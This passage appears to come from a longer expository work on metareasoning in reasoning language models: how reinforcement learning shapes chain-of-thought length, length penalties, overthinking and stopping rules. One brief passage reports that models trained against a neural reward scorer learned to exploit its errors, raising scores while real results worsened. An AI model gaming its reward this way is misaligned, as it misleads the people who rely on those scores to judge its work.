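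How much any metalevel policy can help depends on how badly the agent behaves without one. Lin and colleagues defined the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of the agent's initial rule of thumb divided by its expected cost under optimal metareasoning. Since they could not compute the optimal policy, they used the cost of a perfect plan that takes no time to find, which gives an upper bound on the gap. They tested agents on a 100-by-100 grid with winds that push the agent. In one version the rule of thumb cost 1,089 and the perfect plan 103.9, so the gap was at most 10.5. Their program estimated the value of more planning from how much the last round had improved its plan, without any learning in advance, and it beat simpler policies even when those policies used their best settings.

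The program did worse when the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it was planning. It sometimes planned for so long that the agent got stuck, whereas planning for one to three rounds and then acting was close to optimal. When the researchers added winds that could carry the agent back, the program did much better, even though the upper bound on the gap at the starting square fell from 3.8 to 1.8. Apparently, a mistake about how long to plan matters less when the agent can recover from it.

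### Neural networks that decide how long to compute

Neural networks can also learn when to stop computing while they learn a task. Alex Graves, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed this in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and Graves let it repeat its processing step on each item. After each repetition, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and it moves to the next item when these numbers add up to almost 1. During training, extra steps add a small penalty to the network's error, which discourages steps that do not help.

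The networks did much better on artificial problems such as adding and sorting numbers. When Graves trained one to predict the next character in Wikipedia text, accuracy hardly improved, but the network spent more steps where the text was hard to predict, such as at the spaces between words. It had learned to vary the number of steps without estimating how much another step would help.

Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a network to choose what to compute as well as how much. The task was to steer a simulated spaceship to a target with a single burst of thrust, despite the gravity of nearby planets. Before firing, a controller could try out possible bursts on models of the physics that differed in accuracy and in the computation they required. A second network, the metacontroller, chose which model to use next and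 when to stop. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each trial. It ran more trials on harder problems and took into account both the reliability of the models and the computation they required. Its combined penalty for missing the target and running trials was lower than that of controllers with a fixed number of trials.

This is a small example of choosing among kinds of thinking, the third of Russell's requirements. But people had supplied the list of models, and every model evaluated proposed bursts of thrust, so the metacontroller never had to combine different kinds of results the way Lee Sedol does.

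### How people learn to direct their thinking

Psychologists have applied similar ideas to people. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk published by the website Edge, describes an approach called resource rationality. The aim is to find the strategy that best balances the quality of a person's actions against the resources her thinking uses, given the computations she can perform and the resources each one takes. This applies bounded optimality to the mind, and Griffiths acknowledges the connection to Russell's work.

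One of Griffiths's examples is the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme events such as shark attacks. If a person judges an action by imagining a few possible outcomes, each as often as it really happens, she will usually miss a rare disaster. In Russian roulette, she would need to imagine dozens of pulls of the trigger to be almost certain of noticing the bullet. Griffiths cites a mathematical result that a small sample is most reliable when it includes outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much is at stake. A person who thinks this way will overestimate how common disasters are, but will make better decisions for the amount of thought she puts in.

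The example shows that a bias can be a sensible use of limited thought, but not that people learn such strategies. Other experiments come closer to showing this. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder and colleagues (2014) found that people quickly learned to choose well between different strategies for sorting a list. Callaway and colleagues reviewed several such studies and concluded that people seem to learn to use features of the task and their current beliefs to predict how useful a mental operation will be. In at least some cases, the mechanism appears to be model-free reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats what has worked before without working out why.

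These findings support Russell's remark that people have to learn how to think. But the findings come mostly from laboratory tasks, where people soon find out whether a way of thinking worked. A scientist who spends a year on the wrong question gets much slower feedback. The sorting experiment also tested only selection among known algorithms. Griffiths distinguishes this from discovering a new algorithm by combining pieces of computation, which he considers the more interesting problem.

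### Calculating a value and following a policy

An agent can stop thinking at the right point by calculating that more thought is not worth the time it takes, as Russell's Othello program did approximately. It can also learn a policy that produces the same behaviour, as Graves's network did, even if nothing inside it represents the value of a computation. Callaway's method lies in between, since the program calculates rough measures of benefit and has learned how much weight to give them.

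A chess grandmaster may spend twenty minutes on one move and twenty seconds on the next. She nearly always stops when further thought would not have changed her move, but she cannot explain how she knows. We have no evidence that she manages her mental activity, if that means calculating the value of each computation. By the standard of bounded optimality, which depends only on results, she manages it very well. Russell and Subramanian wrote of an agent that "what counts in the first instance is what it does". Russell called for good decisions reached quickly, so it would be strange to say that the grandmaster lacks the ability because she cannot describe it.

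Awareness of a possible mistake does not guarantee good control over thinking either. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews evidence that people take longer over such problems, and feel less confident about them, than over versions without a tempting wrong answer. They seem to notice that they might be wrong, but many still stop thinking.

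The difference between calculating and following a policy matters most when conditions change. In the earlier choice between options A and B, finding out B's value had a benefit of 4. An agent that has learned to check B when checking takes resources worth 1 gains 3 each time. If checking starts to take resources worth 5, an agent that calculates will stop immediately. An agent with a learned policy may keep checking, and lose 1 each time, until it learns to stop, unless its policy already accounts for the resources used. The grandmaster could likewise spend too long thinking in her first games of speed chess.

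Stopping at the right time under familiar conditions is therefore limited evidence that a system controls how long it thinks. A chess player who spends ten minutes on every move will sometimes stop at the right time by luck. A grandmaster's thinking time depends on how much more thought is likely to help, and an observer can test this by giving her easier and harder positions or by changing how much time she has left. The observer doesn't need to know how she decides, so the same test works on a language model that learned during training when to stop.

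## How reinforcement learning shapes a model's reasoning

A language model can do a lot of computation without controlling it. The simplest way to make a model think is to prompt it with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", or with a few worked examples. The model then writes intermediate steps before its answer, because text like the prompt usually continues that way, and it solves more mathematics and logic problems correctly. The procedure includes no comparison of the benefit of another step with the time it takes.

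De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, measured how far this prompted thinking adapts to the question. They tested small versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. A question counted as easy if the model got it right without a chain of thought, and otherwise as hard. They told one model, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, to think step by step, use as few steps as possible and answer as soon as it was ready. It wrote an average of 222 tokens for hard questions and 221 for easy ones. The two base models, which lacked that training, adapted more when given worked examples. The smaller wrote 19 percent fewer tokens for easy questions than for hard ones, and the larger wrote 23.5 percent fewer.

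Thinking sometimes made the answers worse. On the common-sense questions, the smaller base model scored 56.2 when it answered immediately and 43.3 when it first reasoned in the style of worked examples. An agent in Russell and Wefald's theory can always keep its original choice. A language model lacks this protection because it computes its answer from all the text so far, and a mistaken step can make it miss a question it would have answered correctly right away.

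Another way to add computation is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can produce a different chain each time. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), this kind of voting raised the language model Minerva's score on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, and the gain levelled off before 100 samples.

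Voting over a fixed number of chains wastes computation that a good metalevel policy would save. Once 33 of 64 chains agree on an answer, the other 31 cannot change the result, but the model generates them anyway. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. The model also generates each chain without access to the others, so all 64 may work out the same first step.

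OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports scores for both approaches on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent with one answer per problem and 13.4 percent with a vote over 64 answers. o1 scored 74.4 percent with one answer. OpenAI did not give the length of the chains, and o1's may have been many times longer than GPT-4o's, so the figures do not compare the models at equal computation. But 64 times as much computation raised GPT-4o's score by only about 4 points, so o1 cannot simply have been doing more of what GPT-4o already did.

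### How the training works

OpenAI published few details of o1's training, but it wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to think productively, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, infers that o1 runs no separate search program, and that training improved a kind of search the model performs in the text it generates.

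The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. The peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two models. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had learned only to predict text. R1, the version for general use, also learned from examples. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions and processed each one as follows.

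1. The model writes 16 chains of thought, each ending in an answer.

2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A further reward of equal weight is for enclosing the thinking in the required markers.

3. The program compares each chain with the others for the same question. The advantage of chain i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards.

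4. The program adjusts the network so that chains with a positive advantage become more probable and chains with a negative advantage less so. Limits on the size of the adjustment keep the network from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 chains are right and all 16 have the required format. Each right chain then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one chain is right, its advantage is about 3.87, so a right chain has a stronger effect on the model when the question is hard and few chains succeed. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

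This is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the result. The researchers did not grade individual steps. They also avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning, because they had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit errors in such a network's scores. When they tried a network that scored helpfulness, the scores rose while the model's results in programming contests got worse.

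DeepSeek needed questions with answers that a program could check reliably, so its set of 26,000 mathematics problems left out proofs, which are hard to verify. For tasks such as writing, it relied on examples from people and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. The model therefore learned how to direct its thinking mostly from problems that gave quick feedback on whether its answers were right. The laboratory tasks that psychologists use to study metareasoning also give people this kind of feedback.

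### Why this can train a metalevel policy

A reasoning model fits the metalevel decision process of Hay and his co-authors fairly well. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, each token is a computation, and the marker that closes the thinking is the action that ends deliberation. The network assigns a probability to every token, including the marker, so it is a randomized metalevel policy, which the theory allows.

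A model uses the same sequence of tokens to work on a problem and to control its reasoning. Halfway through some algebra, it might continue the calculation with the next term, write "wait", or write the marker that ends its thinking. "Wait" doesn't advance the algebra, but it makes the model much more likely to check its earlier steps. If chains that include a check at such points reach the right answer more often, training will make "wait" more probable there, even though nobody has told the model when checking is useful.

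Training doesn't identify which tokens deserve credit for a correct answer. When a chain succeeds, training makes any pointless detour in it more probable, along with the step that solved the problem. Over many samples, the detour should appear in wrong chains about as often as in right ones, so the adjustments to its probability roughly cancel out, while those for the useful step accumulate. This process is slow, and it works less well against habits that are merely useless than against habits that cause mistakes.

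DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of processor time. The trained model needs no separate calculation to decide what to think about next, because it makes that decision by writing the next token. As with Callaway's learned policies, the regress of deciding how to decide stops because most of the computation is done during training, before the agent has to act.

The value of a metalevel policy included a penalty for computation, −cN, but with a pure outcome reward c is zero, so a right answer earns 1 whether it takes 300 tokens or 30,000. Extra thought gives a higher expected reward if it makes a right answer even slightly more likely, and leaves the expected reward unchanged if it has no effect on the answer. Without the penalty, the upper bound on an optimal agent's average amount of thinking also no longer applies.

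Other parts of training can still affect length. Every chain has a maximum length, and a model that reaches it before answering gets no reward for accuracy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, subtracts a small amount from the reward at every token for departing from the original model. The DeepSeek team pointed out that this may penalize length and keep responses from growing.

The way an algorithm distributes reward within a response also affects how long a model reasons. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) points out that if an algorithm spreads the reward evenly over a response's tokens, each token of a short response receives more, which biases training against long reasoning. A penalty spread the same way is smaller for each token of a long wrong response than for each token of a short one. Such an algorithm therefore unintentionally favours short responses when the answer is right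 and long ones when it is wrong.

### R1-Zero's chains grow longer

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent with voting. Early accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), put the score without voting at 71.0 percent. On the hardest problems in another mathematics set, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent. The average response grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

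Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation. The reward included no bonus for longer chains, which supports their explanation, but the maximum response length also had an effect. When the team doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had apparently been cutting off useful reasoning.

Making a model's responses longer doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a small model's reasoning about images by rewarding longer responses. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. R1-Zero's reasoning chains presumably grew because the extra tokens contained work that led to right answers. A model rewarded for length itself can add any tokens, whether or not they help it reach the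 right answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain. For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of long reasoning in a conversational style, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero. DeepSeek warned that the vivid, first-person quality of R1's thinking mainly reflects its engineers' choices and does not show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

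The examples may also have taught R1 part of its control over length. According to Guo and colleagues, R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which a fixed vote cannot do, although it still thinks too long about some easy questions. But according to the longer paper, the team deliberately prepared short chains for problems such as 1 + 1. R1's short chains on such problems are therefore weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can teach. R1-Zero is the better test because it had no such examples.

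### Putting a price on length

The obvious remedy is to restore the missing term −cN by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. If a right answer adds 1 to the reward and each token subtracts 0.0001, another 2,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least 20 percentage points. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several variants. Arora and Zanette balance correctness against the amount of reasoning, Xiang and colleagues adjust the penalty according to how often the model solves a problem, and ThinkPrune lowers the maximum length in stages during training.

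Someone has to choose how heavily to penalize time spent reasoning. Horvitz's medical program could in principle base the penalty on the harm that a minute's delay does to a patient. A developer training a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a user wants help with a crossword or a bridge design, and a fixed penalty per token is the same for both.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports experiments on models trained to make decisions, in which the length penalty applied only beyond a set number of tokens. Starting the penalty at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but accuracy on pairs of demanding test cases was only 52.9 percent. With no penalty, accuracy rose to 61.7 percent and the chains were 40 percent longer. About a third of them reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished, compared with about a tenth when the penalty started at 3,072. Rewarding only right answers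 evidently did not teach these models to finish reliably within the token limit.

L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck published in 2025, lets the user decide how long the model reasons. The prompt specifies a number of tokens, and in the basic version the reward for a right answer shrinks as the model's actual token count gets further from that number. This teaches the model to use a given token budget well, but not to judge whether the question needs that budget. Similarly, AlphaGo did not decide how long to search in DeepMind's tournament.

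Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, try to reward useful thinking directly. They divide a chain of thought into blocks and estimate, after each one, how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop there. Each block earns a bonus equal to the change in that probability, on top of the reward for the final answer. Suppose the probability starts at 0.2 and is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after three successive blocks. Their bonuses are 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The second block earns no bonus because it made no progress, even though the chain as a whole succeeded. On mathematics problems, Qu and colleagues reported that their method improved accuracy two to three times as much as outcome rewards alone, with about 1.5 times the token efficiency.

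The bonus is close to Russell and Wefald's value of a computation before they subtract for the time it takes, and it has the same weakness of judging one step at a time. A block equivalent to revealing the first of the two hidden bits would earn no bonus, although it was half of the solution. The reward for the final answer partly compensates for this, because it still goes to the whole chain.

### A reward taken from the theory

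De Sabbata and colleagues took their reward from the value of computation itself. For a question x, a right answer y and a chain of thought z, it is

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

Here π(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the chain, and π(y | x) is the probability that it does so without one. l(z) is the length of the chain in tokens, and γ is the penalty per token. Both probabilities come from the model, so the method needs no separate judge.

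Suppose each token subtracts 0.001 from a chain's score. On an easy question, a chain of 200 tokens raises the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.99. The gain in log-probability is about 0.04 and the tokens subtract 0.2, so the chain scores about −0.16, which is worse than answering at once. On a hard question, a chain of 1,000 tokens raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60. The gain is about 2.48 and the tokens subtract 1, so this chain scores about +1.48 despite being five times as long.

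The reward differs from the value of a decision because it is based on the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Raising that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases the reward by about 4.6, nearly twice as much as raising it from 0.05 to 0.60, although the model would still be wrong 99 times in 100. Calculating the reward also requires the right answer, which is available only in training. The trained model follows a policy that this calculation helped to shape and does not calculate the value of anything itself, much as the grandmaster follows a policy that came from experience.

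During training, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The program kept those that scored above the average for that question and trained the model to imitate them. It did this five times, with up to 4,096 questions. The group compared the result with STaR, a similar method that keeps every chain leading to a right answer, whatever its length. The table also includes versions of Llama that were only prompted.

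| Model | Method | Overall score | Tokens, hard questions | Tokens, easy questions | Easy shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Prompt only | 53.2 | 222 | 221 | 0.5% |
| | STaR | 47.4 | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| | De Sabbata and colleagues | 50.1 | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Prompt only | 60.9 | 228 | 226 | 0.9% |
| | STaR | 61.9 | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
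| | De Sabbata and colleagues | 63.5 | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

Their method used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than STaR on average, and its small advantage in accuracy is within the margin of error. On the smaller model, it also made thinking more selective. On the larger one, the relative difference in length of reasoning between easy and hard questions is the same as for STaR, so the penalty per token made the model think less about everything without improving how it divided its effort. Rewarding right answers without penalizing length had already raised this difference from 23.5 percent, for the base model with only worked examples, to 35.9 percent.

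The length penalty may have been too high to make the larger model more selective. It was 0.1 per token, a hundred times the figure in the worked example. Taken literally, this means that a chain 50 tokens longer than another must make the right answer about 150 times as probable to get the same score, so length will often decide which of the four chains the program keeps. On a broader knowledge test that the training had not covered, the larger model used 28 percent fewer tokens than its STaR counterpart but scored 36.4 against 40.2, a difference close to the limit of what chance could explain.

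In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) accept these results as evidence that the theory can work in a modern system, but note that the method improves a model's existing reasoning without adding a component to monitor it. They are right, but by the standard of bounded optimality, a separate monitoring component would matter only if it improved results.

Methods published in 2026 separate the control of thinking from the thinking itself in different ways. In *AdaThinking-E*, the model's first token determines whether it thinks at all. The method rewards that token separately, so its credit does not depend on the thousands of tokens that may follow. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and uses a separate controller to reassess the value of further reasoning as the chain develops. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a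 model a fixed token allowance to share across several problems. They first teach it to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether to attempt it, and then apply reinforcement learning under the allowance. Using a token on one problem means giving up whatever it could have gained on the remaining problems, so the penalty for using it is no longer arbitrary.

### New ability or better selection

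Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. If none of the 16 chains reaches the right answer, the model learns nothing from that question. The training may therefore add no new ability, and only make the model more likely to pick lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the trained models did better than their base models. With enough attempts, often in the hundreds, the base models solved more problems. They concluded that training had made the models more likely to answer correctly on any one attempt but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

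A model trained with reinforcement learning can outperform its base model with one attempt per problem but fall behind with many. Suppose the base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, while the trained model solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 5 percent. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4 percent chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on AlphaGo's network, which won more games but became less useful for guiding search.

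Other researchers have challenged both the measurement and the conclusion. Wen and colleagues argued later in 2025 that a base model with hundreds of attempts often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which is easy when the answer is a short number. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on how long the training lasts and how familiar the problems are, so one short training run on mathematics isn't enough to establish it.

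DeepSeek concluded that its base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. The model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many written-out examples of reasoning, so it could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not included them on purpose.

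A correct solution that appears once in 200 attempts is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which attempt it is. OpenAI encountered this problem when a version of o1 competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. With 50 submissions per problem, chosen by a selection procedure, the system scored 213 points, compared with the 156 it would have scored by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could write much better programs than the ones it submitted under the contest's rules. Counting a problem as solved when any of hundreds of attempts succeeds leaves out both the computation used and the work of recognising the right answer.

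The claim that training only selects is therefore less of a problem for metareasoning than it sounds, because the theory asks an agent to choose well among the computations it can already perform. If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning taught models which lines of thought to follow among those they had learned from human writing. Imitation would then have supplied much of the variety that Russell said nobody knew how to organize, and reinforcement learning would have supplied at least some of the organization. The range of thinking would be limited to what the base model had learned, and reinforcement learning might narrow it.

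If Liu, Diao and colleagues are right, training can also go beyond that range. This would be closer to discovering new ways of thinking, which Griffiths considered the more interesting problem. But a model that solves a problem its base model never solved may only have learned to carry out a long series of familiar steps without a mistake. If each of 100 steps is 90 percent reliable, the whole series succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, but at 99 percent reliability it succeeds more than a third of the time.

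## Knowing when to stop thinking

Partway through a chain of thought, a reasoning model usually has an answer it could already give. Whether it should stop depends on how likely that answer is to be right compared with the final answer it would reach by continuing. If the current answer has an 80% chance of being right and the final answer would have a 75% chance, the model should stop, because continuing would use more tokens and lower its expected accuracy by 5 percentage points.

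Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, call the chance that the current answer is right the commitment, and the chance that the final answer will be right the verdict. The value of continuing is then

Φ − π − λE[K],

where Φ is the verdict, π is the commitment, E[K] is the expected number of further tokens and λ is the penalty per token. In the example, this comes to −0.05 even if tokens carry no penalty. If the verdict were 0.85, the model should continue only if the expected penalty for the further tokens came to less than 0.05.

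Unlike the agent in Russell and Wefald's theory, a language model can replace a right answer with a wrong one by reasoning further. If 80 of 100 chains in the state described above have the right answer, and continuing spoils 10 of those but corrects 5 of the other 20, 75 chains end up right. A single chain that goes from right to wrong doesn't prove that the model should have stopped, because other chains at the same point may go from wrong to right.

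A forecast of the final answer isn't enough to decide whether to stop. A chain with a commitment of 0.75 and a verdict of 0.50 should stop, while one with a commitment of 0.25 and the same verdict should usually continue, but a perfect forecast gives 0.50 for both. The forecast also doesn't tend to fall when more thinking is about to do harm. Zhou and colleagues prove that an accurate forecast stays the same on average from one step to the next, because it already accounts for what the rest of the chain is likely to do.

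### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking means continuing to think after it has stopped being useful. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of it in reasoning models. When asked to add 2 and 3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer within 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total, working through the sum 13 times. It checked the result by subtraction and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

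The group then gave QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary school to high-school competitions. In more than 92 percent of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution already had it. The models adjusted the length of their responses, with R1 averaging 845 tokens on the easiest set and 2,704 on the hardest. But R1 wrote slightly more separate solutions per problem on the easiest set, 4.5 compared with 4.3, although easy answers presumably need less checking.

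Chen and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of a response's tokens up to the first right answer, counting a response that never gets there as zero. R1 scored between 46 and 51 percent on the three sets. This measure is harsh because a model can't be sure its first answer is right, and a short check may be worthwhile if it catches many of the remaining mistakes. The group found better evidence of waste when they trained QwQ on the model's own responses after removing redundant solutions. The new version used 48.6 percent fewer tokens on the competition problems and was about as accurate.

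A month later, in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers described a different mistake called underthinking, in which a model abandons a promising line of reasoning too early. A model that underthinks can still write thousands of tokens if it keeps changing its approach without following any to the end. On the AIME 2024 problems, wrong responses were on average 225 percent longer than right ones and changed approach 418 percent more often.

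Harder problems could explain both the length and the mistakes, so the group looked for good ideas that the models had dropped. They split each response into separate lines of thought, then gave two other models the right answer and had them judge whether each line could lead to it. More than 70 percent of wrong responses contained at least one line judged able to do so. In one response, the promising idea took up the first 411 of 7,681 tokens.

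The 70 percent figure may be much too high. In the group's test, the judges wrongly approved about 18 percent of bad lines. If such errors were independent, the judges would approve at least one bad line in 87 percent of responses that contained ten. The group's attempt to fix the problem is more convincing. They made words such as "alternatively" less probable while QwQ was writing, so that it would be less likely to change its approach. This required no further training, and they reported higher accuracy on difficult problems.

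### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Chen and colleagues mostly found wasted tokens. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for harmful overthinking, in which further thought lowers accuracy. Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they thought, so the group designed tasks to bring out the problem. The simplest begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits you have, to which the answer is always two. In between are up to five irrelevant pieces of computer code or statements about probability.

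The group varied the length of thinking in two ways. In *controlled overthinking*, they requested different amounts of thinking through token budgets and prompts ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or used a model's built-in effort settings. In *natural overthinking*, they let the model decide how long to think, sampled five responses to each question and compared the shorter with the longer.

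Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost every counting question correctly without extended thinking. Longer thinking lowered its accuracy to between 85 and 90 percent when the distractions were mathematical, and to about 80 percent when they were code. With five mathematical distractions, R1's accuracy under natural overthinking fell from 70 percent in its shortest responses to 30 percent in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and under controlled overthinking it improved with longer thinking when the distractions were code.

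In the reasoning chains that the group could read, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. Familiar wording also misled them. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began applying its mathematics. Adding distractions tended to increase accuracy on these questions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

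Longer thinking also led some models to replace a sensible first guess with a worse one. The group asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Including examples of other students and their grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

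When models choose how long to think, a link between longer responses and mistakes is weak evidence that the extra thinking caused the mistakes. A model that gets confused early may write more and also end up wrong, even if the extra text does no harm. This could explain why longer responses to a set of logic puzzles were consistently less accurate when the models chose the length, while the results were mixed when the researchers set it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell when the researchers made it think longer. This is stronger evidence, although a prompt to think harder may also have led the model to expect a difficult question.

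Another common way of measuring overthinking can make longer reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens spent so far, averaging over the chains that are still running. Suppose three of four running chains have the right answer, and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the running chains falls from 75 to 50 percent, even though no answer has changed.

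Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in the answers. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished chain, made the model answer from the copy and let the original continue. They did this on competition mathematics with a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's chains. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points. Answers in the chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but chains with right answers tended to finish early, which lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. For a larger model of the same type, the improvement was 20.0 points and the drop from early finishes was 24.4. Answers in the chains that kept running improved over this range in all six models the group tested.

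This criticism doesn't explain away Gema and colleagues' results, because they compared responses to the same questions and included every question at each budget. But it does mean a falling accuracy curve alone doesn't show harmful overthinking.

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm directly by sampling four new continuations from each of 379 points at which the smaller model had the right answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. These figures leave out points at which the current answer was wrong and continuing could have corrected it. In practice, the decision to stop has to be made without knowing whether the current answer is right.

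The group then calculated how much accuracy perfect stopping could add. Using the right answers to stop each chain at its best checkpoint would have raised the smaller model's accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 percent and the larger one's from 77.5 to 80.0. Each gain is only two more right answers, out of 110 chains for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. Stopping this way would also have saved 39 percent of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules the group tried on the smaller model raised accuracy while saving tokens.

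Guan, Li and colleagues report much larger losses in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026). They tested six models on mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, cutting off each chain of thought about every 256 tokens and sampling 16 answers from each cut. On average, 64.3 percent of the thinking tokens came after the chain had first reached its highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below that peak.

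The losses varied widely by subject. On the competition problems that Zhou and colleagues also used, the average drop was only 1.83 points, although 78.8 percent of the tokens came after the peak. On the multiple-choice science questions, the drop was 16.98 points.

Chance probably accounts for some of the difference between peak and final accuracy. Suppose a chain has a 50 percent chance of giving the right answer at each of 30 cuts. With 16 sampled answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will be about 75 percent by luck alone, so the chain will appear to have lost about 25 points. This effect is smaller when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Guan and colleagues use the peak only as a reference point and do not claim that a working program could find it.

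They also calculated the best results that different stopping rules could have achieved with hindsight. Full thinking gave the right answer 72 percent of the time. Deciding beforehand whether to think at all could have raised this to about 73 percent, and setting a separate token limit for each question could have raised it to 76 percent. Choosing a stopping point for each chain could have reached 81 percent, or matched the accuracy of full thinking with 14.2 percent of the tokens. Chance inflates the results of this last method most, because hindsight can select any point in a chain where the answer happened to be right. The three published methods they tested all did worse than the best hindsight result for the same kind of rule.

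Both groups found that extra reasoning was much more often wasteful than harmful. In Guan and colleagues' data, most later steps left accuracy unchanged, so a good stopping rule would mainly save tokens.

### Information that models don't use

A model could avoid much of this waste if it could tell when its answer was probably right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They divided chains at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", where a new attempt often begins. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the hidden state at the end of each attempt whether that attempt's answer is right.

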